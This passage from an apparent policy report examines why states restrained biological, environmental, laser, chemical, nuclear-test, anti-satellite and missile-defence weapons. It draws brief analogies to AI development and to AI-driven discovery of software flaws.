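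The staff did consider attacks on Americans. They thought that virtually any industrial nation could make germ weapons, and that a secret attack could kill a large part of the US population. But they thought little could be done beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices, since the country might never find out who had attacked it. An American germ arsenal would not have helped. In the model's terms, *r* was potentially large but made no difference to the choice, and the loss from lacking the weapon, *l*, was close to zero.

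### Redundancy, weaker states and Vietnam

The government's treatment of chemical weapons in the same review supports the view that low utility was decisive. Officials kept gas because they thought it might deter a Soviet gas attack in Europe. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decision, required officials to stop using the combined term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to two separate programmes. This separation allowed the United States to give up biological weapons without endangering its chemical programme.

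Biological weapons seem to have been the easy part of the decision. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of the declassified record, the Council meeting before the announcement focused on chemical warfare policy. Bidgood and Revill quote the minutes, which describe the retaliatory value of biological weapons as "not great".

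Redundancy cannot be a complete explanation, however, because the Soviet Union also had a vast nuclear arsenal and kept its biological weapons. A nuclear arsenal lets a government give up biological weapons with little sacrifice, but the government must still want to give them up.

A second rival explanation is that the United States feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Biological weapons were cheap and might have let small countries offset American nuclear power. A 1964 CIA report found that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to acquiring at least some chemical or biological capability. Tucker reads Nixon's renunciation as partly an attempt to persuade those countries that biological weapons were not worth having, although the secret trials had suggested that they were.

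This is plausible, and Bidgood and Revill also list proliferation among the likely causes. But the staff summary contains no argument that giving up the weapons would stop others from acquiring them. It mentions how easily other countries could make them, but chiefly in its assessment of the threat. Fear of proliferation is a fear of exposure to third parties, which the two superpowers could have shared without either being afraid of its own germs.

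Nixon also had political motives. The United States was under heavy criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and some 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a review of its policy. In 1968 an open-air nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had gone wrong and killed 3,000 sheep. The staff summary describes the political consequences of a full germ capability as "unacceptable". Nixon wanted to appear as a peacemaker, and giving up germ weapons would do almost no military harm. According to Bidgood and Revill, he was privately dismissive of the convention that followed.

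The weapons' low utility is the best-supported explanation for the decision, and political pressure helps explain its timing. Concern about weaker states probably also contributed. The fear that American germs would come back to harm Americans appears mostly in the speech.

### The 1972 convention and the Soviet programme

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970, and the Soviets submitted a draft on biological weapons alone in 1971. In August 1971 the superpowers submitted identical texts. The historian Nicholas Sims, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, thinks they "gutted" the British proposal. Both governments seem to have used the talks partly to prepare for negotiations on nuclear arms, which they cared about more.

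The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They must destroy or convert any weapons they have. Defensive research remains legal, and the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

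The United States destroyed its stockpile and converted the facilities to other uses. It published details of the work and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union instead set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that concealed weapons research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Tucker writes that the Soviet programme "later dwarfed the others in scale and scope".

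The programme soon harmed the country that ran it. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the weapons work continued. Soviet scientists also produced smallpox, which, unlike the American agents, spreads readily from person to person. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980 and stopped vaccinating against it, so an outbreak would have threatened Soviet citizens as much as anyone else. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

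The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest evidence against the claim that danger to oneself is enough to produce restraint. Soviet leaders kept building these weapons even though they had signed a treaty banning them, had a nuclear deterrent and had seen one of the weapons kill their own people.

Why they did so is less clear. They may have thought the Americans were cheating as well. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview with Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, who said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. In a trust dilemma, that belief would explain Soviet behaviour even if *s* was fairly large. Soviet leaders may also have wanted an advantage over a rival that had disarmed, and did not expect to get caught. The two explanations differ on whether the Soviet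 Union would have kept a promise it thought was mutual. Under either explanation, *s* was too small to guarantee Soviet restraint regardless of what Soviet leaders believed about the United States.

Inspections might have helped in both cases, by reassuring a suspicious government or exposing a dishonest one. They would have been complicated, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow an agent for a weapon. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001.

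Regis calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others cheated. Tucker thinks this is much too harsh and that many more countries would have sought germ weapons if the United States had not made them disreputable. Nobody can test this directly, but some states did ignore the norm. Iraq, which had signed the convention without ratifying it, produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. Tucker's claim is also about smaller countries that might have followed an American example. Even if it is correct, it gives little reason to expect restraint from the main rival, whose restraint matters most in a race between two powers.

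### Cloud seeding and the Environmental Modification Convention

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 secret missions over Indochina, seeding clouds with silver iodide and lead iodide. The aim was to lengthen the monsoon and wash out the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. A newspaper columnist revealed the operation in 1971, and defence officials described it to a Senate committee in 1974. They estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but it was hard to be sure because nobody knew how much rain would have fallen anyway, and seeding needs suitable clouds to work.

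Political pressure grew as the details emerged, and in 1973 the Senate passed a resolution in favour of a treaty. In July 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to hold talks because, they said, environmental warfare could have widespread, long-lasting and severe effects on human welfare. Those effects could include harm to the country that used it, because weather crosses borders. But the two leaders did not say that either country feared its own techniques, and they were largely concerned about what science might make possible later. The two governments submitted identical draft treaties in 1975, as they had for biological weapons.

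The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Any one of the three is enough. The negotiators recorded what they meant by each:

- Widespread effects cover an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
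- Severe effects involve serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

They also listed phenomena that such techniques might cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in ocean currents and damage to the ozone layer.

The threshold exempts small operations. Seeding on the scale of the Indochina campaign would probably have crossed it, because the missions covered large areas over several rainy seasons, but clearing fog from an enemy airfield for a morning probably would not. Several governments objected during the negotiations that a threshold would imply permission for anything below it. The convention also allows research and peaceful use of the same methods, so a country can keep a large cloud-seeding programme for its farmers. Like the biological convention, it has no inspectors, and states that suspect a violation can complain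 to the Security Council.

Compliance with the convention looks good, and no party has brought a formal complaint. The best-known test came in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Lawyers disagreed about whether burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process, and in any case Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it.

But the parties gave up very little. The one technique that a military had used on a large scale had uncertain results, and the more frightening techniques on the negotiators' list, such as steering hurricanes, did not exist. The convention would be stronger evidence that shared danger motivates restraint if a state had found a reliable way to cause a drought in an enemy's country and then declined to use it.

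### Blinding lasers

Lasers that could permanently blind soldiers were much closer to practical use. The US Army had sent prototypes of two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but had not used them. By 1995 it was preparing to produce the hand-held Laser Countermeasures System, in a programme expected to be worth $250 million. The device's official purpose was to disable enemy optical equipment. According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Human Rights Watch had obtained an Army legal review and reported that the device could also burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away.

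Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, and the United States resisted the idea for 22 years. As late as January 1995, an American delegate said that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and commanders feared war crimes charges if one of these lasers blinded somebody by accident.

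The International Committee of the Red Cross argued against blinding lasers on humanitarian and strategic grounds. Its public campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The committee also warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at its meetings expected the weapons to spread to repressive governments, terrorists and criminals, and estimated that rich countries would have the technology to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) says that this reasoning "helped convince militaries" that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did.

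The argument is close to mutual vulnerability, but the danger it describes comes from other people's lasers. Unlike a pathogen, a laser does not infect the side that uses it. Its owner is at risk mainly because the weapon could be stolen, copied or sold, and eventually used against the owner's troops. A well-equipped army might have more to lose from this than a poor one, since it depends heavily on highly trained pilots and gunners, and a cheap laser could instantly blind them and end their careers.

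Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the laser ban and published its account to argue for a similar ban on autonomous weapons, so it had an interest in showing that the arguments worked. The timing of the American reversal only partly supports its claim. In early 1995, news appeared that a Chinese state company, China North Industries, was openly selling a laser to "injure or dizzy" enemy soldiers, which suggested that the weapons were about to spread. Yet the American government kept opposing a ban into the summer.

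Meanwhile, pressure grew in the United States. Human Rights Watch exposed ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry at the end of July. On 1 September, about three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the hand-held laser on 12 October, just over a month after the Army had awarded the first production contract.

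Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. His reasons, stigma and low utility, did not include fear for American soldiers, though that fear may have weighed on some officials during what Arkin calls an intense and often emotional debate. Germany did raise the danger to soldiers in the negotiations. When the Americans asked for wording that would protect their soldiers from prosecution, Germany replied that without a precise ban, soldiers were more likely to be victims of the weapon than defendants in a trial.

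The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The Red Cross had wanted a plain prohibition on blinding as a method of war, but the protocol is narrower. It does not forbid research or manufacture, and it permits dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. It also exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. The United States insisted on this exemption, with British support. Campaigners objected that it left soldiers looking through binoculars or gunsights unprotected.

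States have largely kept to the ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 that nobody, including states that had not joined the ban, had produced these weapons or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production seems to conflict with the Chinese sales effort and the American prototypes, but no clear case of use in war is known. In 2018, the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its pilots, and in 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its coast guard crew with a laser. Because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, a government can deny that such incidents violate it.

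Watts writes that states agreed to the blinding laser protocol before any of them had deployed the weapon. That slightly overstates the case, given the Gulf War prototypes, but the ban preceded widespread deployment, so it fits the definition of a preemptive ban better than the biological or environmental convention does. China's delegation said it was the first time that states had outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it.

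### Which weapons accept regulation

Two studies use a much longer list of cases to examine why some limits on weapons last and others fail. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) distinguish between desirability, or whether states want a limit, and feasibility, or whether they can make it work.

The desirability of a ban depends on the weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately, makes crises less stable or threatens the political order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far worse than gas by almost any humanitarian measure, but states have found them too useful to give up.

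For a ban to be feasible, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what is prohibited, the practical ability to comply, and some way to see whether others are complying. The chances are better when fewer countries have to cooperate. Simple, complete bans have usually worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which tend to collapse in wartime. The environmental convention is an exception. It prohibits only large effects but has held, probably because states have had little reason to break it.

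The laser protocol has two advantages: permanent blinding seems especially cruel, and armies can get a similar battlefield effect from a dazzler. Scharre and Lamberth also conclude from its wording that an early ban has a better chance if it addresses the intent behind a weapon than if it relies on technical details, because it is hard to predict how a new technology will develop. They doubt that states could ban military AI as a whole, because "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas", but they think limits on particular uses may be possible.

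Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six properties of the weapons themselves:

| Property | Effect on regulation, according to Watts |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise inaccessible targets or can win wars |
| Novelty | Mixed: states accepted early limits on gas and germs but resisted them on submarines and, for years, on lasers |
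| Deployment | Weapons that armies have not yet widely adopted are easier to limit |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons whose wounds military hospitals can treat are harder to limit |
| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the balance of power usually escape regulation |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes limits more likely |

Watts agrees with Scharre and Lamberth that effectiveness is the most important factor. Their apparent disagreement about disruptive weapons arises mostly because they address different stages of banning a weapon. Powerful states often try to ban a weapon that threatens their position, as the medieval Church tried to ban the crossbow. According to Watts, they rarely succeed, because the threat to them makes the weapon attractive to everyone else. This counts against the hope that fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" could sustain a ban, because the strong states that fear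 the weapon are asking for restraint from the weaker states that have the most reason to want it.

Neither study treats a weapon's danger to its owner as a separate factor. Watts mentions that gas and germs can blow back on friendly forces, but only as one of several reasons why they are less effective than flamethrowers and other portable incendiary weapons. Scharre and Lamberth give a large role to reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind, which is deterrence rather than shared danger. They think this fear restrains armies in wartime much more than law does.

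Both studies rely on broad comparisons of a few dozen cases, and Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities can matter more than a weapon's properties. It is also easy to call a weapon ineffective after states have given it up, and the American germ trials show that the judgement could have gone the other way. Still, Watts's account of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt that a shared danger is decisive. He observes that nuclear states have not accepted specific limits under the law of war on how they may use these weapons, even with the prospect of human annihilation.

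### How the explanations compare

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for restraint in each case. The Soviet germ programme has its own row because restraint failed there, which counts against any explanation that predicts restraint in that case.

| Case | Own exposure | Rival exposure | Low utility | Stigma | Spread to weaker states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Weak: prominent in the speech, but not in the secret summary | Weak: officials saw the danger but no remedy | Strong | Moderate: Vietnam raised the political cost | Moderate |
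| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Contradicted: the programme survived a lethal leak | May have encouraged building | Contradicted: nuclear arms did not make germs unwanted | Led to secrecy, not restraint | Little evidence |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Possible, but not recorded as a motive | Possible | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Weak, except through copying and sales | Moderate | Strong for the United States | Strong | Moderate |

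The environmental convention does not show whether fear or low military utility led to restraint, because states would give up a weapon with almost no military value whether or not they feared it. The American decision to give up germ weapons has a similar problem, because officials counted poor control as one reason for the weapons' low utility, so the two explanations overlap. The decision does suggest that redundancy mattered more than fear of an epidemic at home, since the secret summary gives redundancy as a reason and does not mention such an epidemic.

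The laser protocol comes closer to isolating one cause. It shows that rivals can accept a ban on a weapon that poses almost no direct danger to its user. But stigma, the risk to a country's own soldiers and the spread of cheap copies were all reasons to accept the ban in 1995, and the American government changed its mind so quickly that we can't tell from the order of events which mattered most.

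## Historical cases: limits on gas, nuclear tests, anti-satellite weapons and missile defence

Governments often keep a weapon but limit what they do with it, for example by refusing to use it, ending tests in certain places or deploying only a small number. States have accepted such limits on poison gas, nuclear tests, anti-satellite weapons and missile defence. In each case it matters exactly what they gave up.

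### Poison gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or storage. Several governments reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, and the United States and Japan did not ratify the protocol. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that by the end of the Second World War the United States had made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany about 70,000 and Britain about 35,000. Germany's stocks included nerve gases, which the Allies did not have. Yet these countries hardly used gas on the battlefield in Europe.

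One possible reason is that gas endangers the army that releases it. At Loos in 1915, British chlorine drifted back over British troops, but this danger did not stop the British from using gas until the end of that war. By 1939, planners saw the wind mainly as a practical problem. According to SIPRI, a small change in the weather could increase the weight of munitions needed for an attack ten or twenty times. Gas also contaminated ground that the attacker would have to cross, and it filled supply lines with masks, protective clothing and decontaminants. Germany's early campaigns depended on speed, which gas would have reduced. As with American germ weapons, poor control lowered the gain from the weapon (*b*) much more than it raised the harm to its owner (*s*).

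These drawbacks mattered less to an army defending a beach. In 1940, Britain had just over 1,000 tons of mustard gas, a blistering agent, and SIPRI cites evidence that Britain would have used gas if German troops had landed. Germany had a similar opportunity in Normandy in 1944. American general Omar Bradley later wrote that his troops would have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if the Germans had used even a light sprinkling of gas.

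Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why Germany did not use gas in Normandy. The Allies controlled the air and planned to answer a gas attack with two raids within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. Even in 1945, some 25 million Germans had no gas mask. German intelligence also overestimated the threat. When American publications stopped mentioning insecticide research to keep DDT secret, the Germans thought the Americans had discovered nerve gas.

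British officials had the same fear. When the head of the army suggested using gas first in 1940, the Director of Home Defence replied, in a memo quoted by The Herald, that retaliation would be very serious "in this overcrowded little island". Churchill raised the idea again in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. He believed Germany had held back only because it feared retaliation. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013), by the British politician Julian Lewis, recounts that the chiefs of staff objected on purely military grounds and that Churchill reluctantly gave way. Lewis attributes Germany's restraint entirely to deterrence.

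Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not reply in kind, which supports this view. But fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities in the Second World War. The historian Richard Overy points out this paradox in EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy.

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany wanted to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. All three had military value, but only the limit on gas lasted. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) attributes this to the armed services' own beliefs about how to fight, which determined how they reacted when something went wrong. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around strategic bombing, and when German aircraft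 bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. No service was as committed to gas. British Army officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it hindered fast manoeuvre.

Both sides therefore played down incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo in 1939, the Germans assumed the Polish high command had not ordered it. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and largely ignored them, although twelve of their soldiers had mustard gas wounds. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

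A government that feared retaliation would also want to conceal such incidents, so they do not show that culture was the cause. Legro has better evidence from Asia. In 1942, the British Army chose to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China, partly because India was vulnerable to gas. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept evidence of the attacks. This is not decisive either, because German bombs and missiles could still reach Britain.

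The Pacific war in 1945 is a better test, because Germany had surrendered and Japan had little ability to retaliate. That June, 40 per cent of Americans polled in one survey favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties. Soldiers were more cautious about using it first. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan, but 67 per cent supported it only in retaliation.

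The American Joint Chiefs of Staff did not seriously debate using gas before the Allied leaders met at Potsdam in July 1945, and nobody asked President Truman to approve it. Commanders had not wanted to give up shipping space for chemical weapons, so the Pacific bases had only 248,000 of the 1,139,000 chemical bombs they would have needed for the first month. This supports Legro's view that armed services simply did not want gas. However, American planners overestimated Japan's stocks and worried about attacks on Chinese civilians, and the war ended before the invasion in which they might have used gas.

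Armies' lack of interest in gas and their fear of retaliation probably mattered at different times. SIPRI finds that until 1941 or 1942 nobody had enough gas to use it first except as a last resort, largely because armies had not wanted to invest in it. Once stocks had grown, retaliation became the greater worry. Frederic Brown, whose study SIPRI draws on, thinks the armies' failure to adopt gas was the more important cause of restraint overall.

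Neither explanation relies on a country's fear of its own gas, though that gas could be deadly. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Legro reports that the raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the news and kept their stocks because they thought they needed gas to threaten retaliation in kind.

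### Atmospheric nuclear tests

Nuclear tests did much more direct harm to the countries that carried them out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Tests in Nevada exposed Americans living downwind to fallout. Fallout also spread around the world, so each country received some from its rival's tests.

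*I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes how scientists and citizens in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs as if it were calcium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says levels rose markedly in children born after large-scale testing began. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, privately pressed the government about the same danger.

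The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but according to the National Security Archive (2003), pressure on both sides for new tests ended the pause. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Negotiators sought a complete ban for years but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In August 1963 the three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water.

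The superpowers had motives besides fallout. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and each hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. But concern about fallout explains which tests the treaty banned. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the country that carried them out.

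Testing then moved underground. Each superpower carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, and the American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 in 1967. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race", although it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

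Even the limit on fallout was imperfect. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes underground tests that leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, and says the superpowers avoided publicly criticising each other over possible breaches.

In the payoff model, the treaty greatly reduced the harm from a country's own tests but kept most of the benefit of testing. It may also have made a wider ban harder to achieve. According to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, public pressure for a complete ban fell once the most visible tests had ended.

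Mikhail Gorbachev tried to revive the idea in 1985 by halting Soviet tests for five months and offering to continue if the United States stopped too. Bidgood and Revill write that mistrust led the Reagan administration to doubt his good faith. Moscow had also told Washington only a day before the public announcement, which did not help. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Because tests were already underground, neither government had much fallout to fear at home, so the offer depended almost entirely on trust.

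### Anti-satellite weapons

The damage from explosions in space is even harder to confine to an enemy. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months the radiation crippled several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1, and the American satellites Transit 4B and Telstar. Telstar had gone into orbit a day after the test.

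The United States exploded more nuclear weapons at high altitude that autumn. The 1963 treaty ended such tests, but in 1964 the US Air Force deployed nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Johnston Island, the launch site of Starfish Prime. It kept the system until 1975, although any use of the missiles would have endangered American satellites again.

Later weapons destroyed satellites by hitting them, which produced no radiation belt but left fragments that could stay in orbit for years and strike anyone's spacecraft. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites and created more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Russia destroyed an old satellite the same way in 2021 and created more than 1,500. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to shelter from that debris in their capsules.

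In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the Earth to their target without entering orbit. The promise did not depend on what Russia or China did. More than 30 other countries have made the same commitment, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, South Korea and Australia. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the commitment by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against and India abstaining.

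The pledge covers only tests that create debris. A country can still build the missiles, test them by aiming to miss, deploy them, or use them in a war. It can also develop other ways to disable satellites, such as jamming, lasers or spacecraft that approach their target in orbit.

The United States lost little by giving up these tests, because it had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and knew that it could. It also had far more satellites to lose than any other country. That difference would help to explain why its rivals did not follow, as would the value they placed on the tests, which may have been greater.

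Sarah Erickson, in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill, is more hopeful about the pledge. She reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed it and that Italy proposed in 2025 that states consider making it legally binding. But she acknowledges that the major space powers have not yet reciprocated. Most of the countries that joined have never destroyed a satellite, so their promises are little evidence of whether debris would restrain a country that wanted to destroy one.

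### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited a weapon that posed little direct danger to its owner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

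When the Americans proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought it perverse to remain deliberately open to nuclear attack. The first argument for limits was that defence would feed the arms race, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

The second concerned surprise attacks. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield would be almost useless against a full attack, but if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the enemy's warheads, the shield could stop the remaining 100. Both sides would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, the owner to exploit the shield and the enemy to avoid losing its weapons. Without a shield, neither side could expect to escape retaliation.

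In the missile defence case, the vulnerability is to the other side's missiles, so it belongs to deterrence. The superpowers kept their offensive weapons, and the treaty depended on those weapons being able to survive an attack. The defence they gave up also did not work very well. The United States built its one permitted site in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976, within months of it becoming fully operational.

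The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years despite a serious violation, a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet government admitted in 1989 was illegal. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vulnerability to third parties had become a reason to abandon a limit agreed with the main rival.

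The United States is still vulnerable to a Russian attack. It later deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, while Russia had about 1,500 deployed strategic warheads. But Russia could not be sure that the system would stay small. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. In 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield that would also defend against major powers. The hope of partial protection was enough to end the agreement, even though no country had a shield that could stop a full attack.

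*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) suggests that AI powers could borrow the Cold War idea of strategic stability and agree to reduce risks reciprocally. The missile defence treaty is an awkward model for this because it worked while both sides believed that neither could gain an advantage, whereas governments racing to build advanced AI often believe they can.

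### What states gave up and what they kept

| Case | What states gave up | What they kept | Main danger behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1939–45 | Battlefield use between the main European powers | Stocks and factories | The enemy's retaliation |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests and growing arsenals | Fallout from anyone's tests, including their own |
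| Anti-satellite weapons, 2022 | Destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles | The missiles and the option of using them | Debris from anyone's tests |
| Missile defence, 1972–2002 | Nationwide defences | Offensive missiles and one defended site each | An arms race and a first strike |

In these cases, states gave up the particular activity that caused the danger and kept as much of the capability as they could. Fear of their own weapons had the clearest influence on testing, where they could remove much of the harm while giving up little military advantage. If AI developers behave the same way, a firm that fears its own self-copying agents is more likely to move its experiments to an isolated network than to stop building the agents.

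Four cases are too few to establish a rule. They are also not independent, since the United States took part in all of them and Moscow in three, and all four come from a list of limits that states at least partly accepted. States may have limited nuclear and anti-satellite tests because they could check compliance, not because the tests endangered them. Other countries can easily detect explosions in the atmosphere and clouds of debris in orbit. Underground explosions were harder to identify in 1963, and a missile in storage is even harder to detect.

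Some states kept testing despite the risk to themselves. France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, although the fallout reached their own people too. Both were still developing their arsenals and had more to gain from testing than the superpowers did. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test, although it had a space programme and a crew in orbit.

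## Cyber-offence: capability tests and the record of attacks

American and Chinese organisations use many of the same operating systems, browsers and open-source libraries. A flaw in one country's computers therefore usually exists in the other's too. This is the main reason to think AI hacking tools could endanger both rivals.

Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing, had such a flaw. Developers worldwide had built the program into their products. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered that attackers could use it to take over the computers it ran on. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, and the foundation released a fix for everyone. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The flaw had endangered both China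 and the United States, but once it was found, it mattered a great deal who heard about it first.

Software flaws also differ from nuclear fallout because the attacker does not create them. They are already in each side's networks, and they stay there if that side does not look for them. In the payoff model, the harm from the rival's system (*r*) cancelled because building did not reduce it. Building a tool that finds flaws does reduce it, because the owner can repair them before the rival exploits them. Shared software therefore gives each side a reason to build the tool even if it never intends to attack anyone.

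### How the finder can escape the danger

Whoever finds a flaw can repair their own systems first, most easily if the software is open-source, because anyone can alter it privately. Only Microsoft can properly repair Windows, and its patches go to both Chinese and American customers. But attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it can be worse off until they do.

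The finder can also keep the flaw secret. American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide case by case whether to tell the manufacturer or save the flaw for espionage. Since September 2021, China has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws.

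An intelligence agency that keeps a software flaw secret risks a rival finding the same flaw. Suppose the secret is worth 10 units a year to the agency, and its country would lose 100 units if a rival found the flaw. The agency gains by keeping the secret if the chance of a rival finding it is below 10 per cent a year. Estimates of how often others find the same flaw fall on both sides of this threshold. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 attack tools in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used public records of more than 4,000 flaws and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent.

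AI could raise the rate at which rivals find the same flaws, because their models may be similar. An agency that expected this would have more reason to get flaws fixed instead of hoarding them. It would then be showing restraint in how it used flaws, and finding them quickly would become even more valuable.

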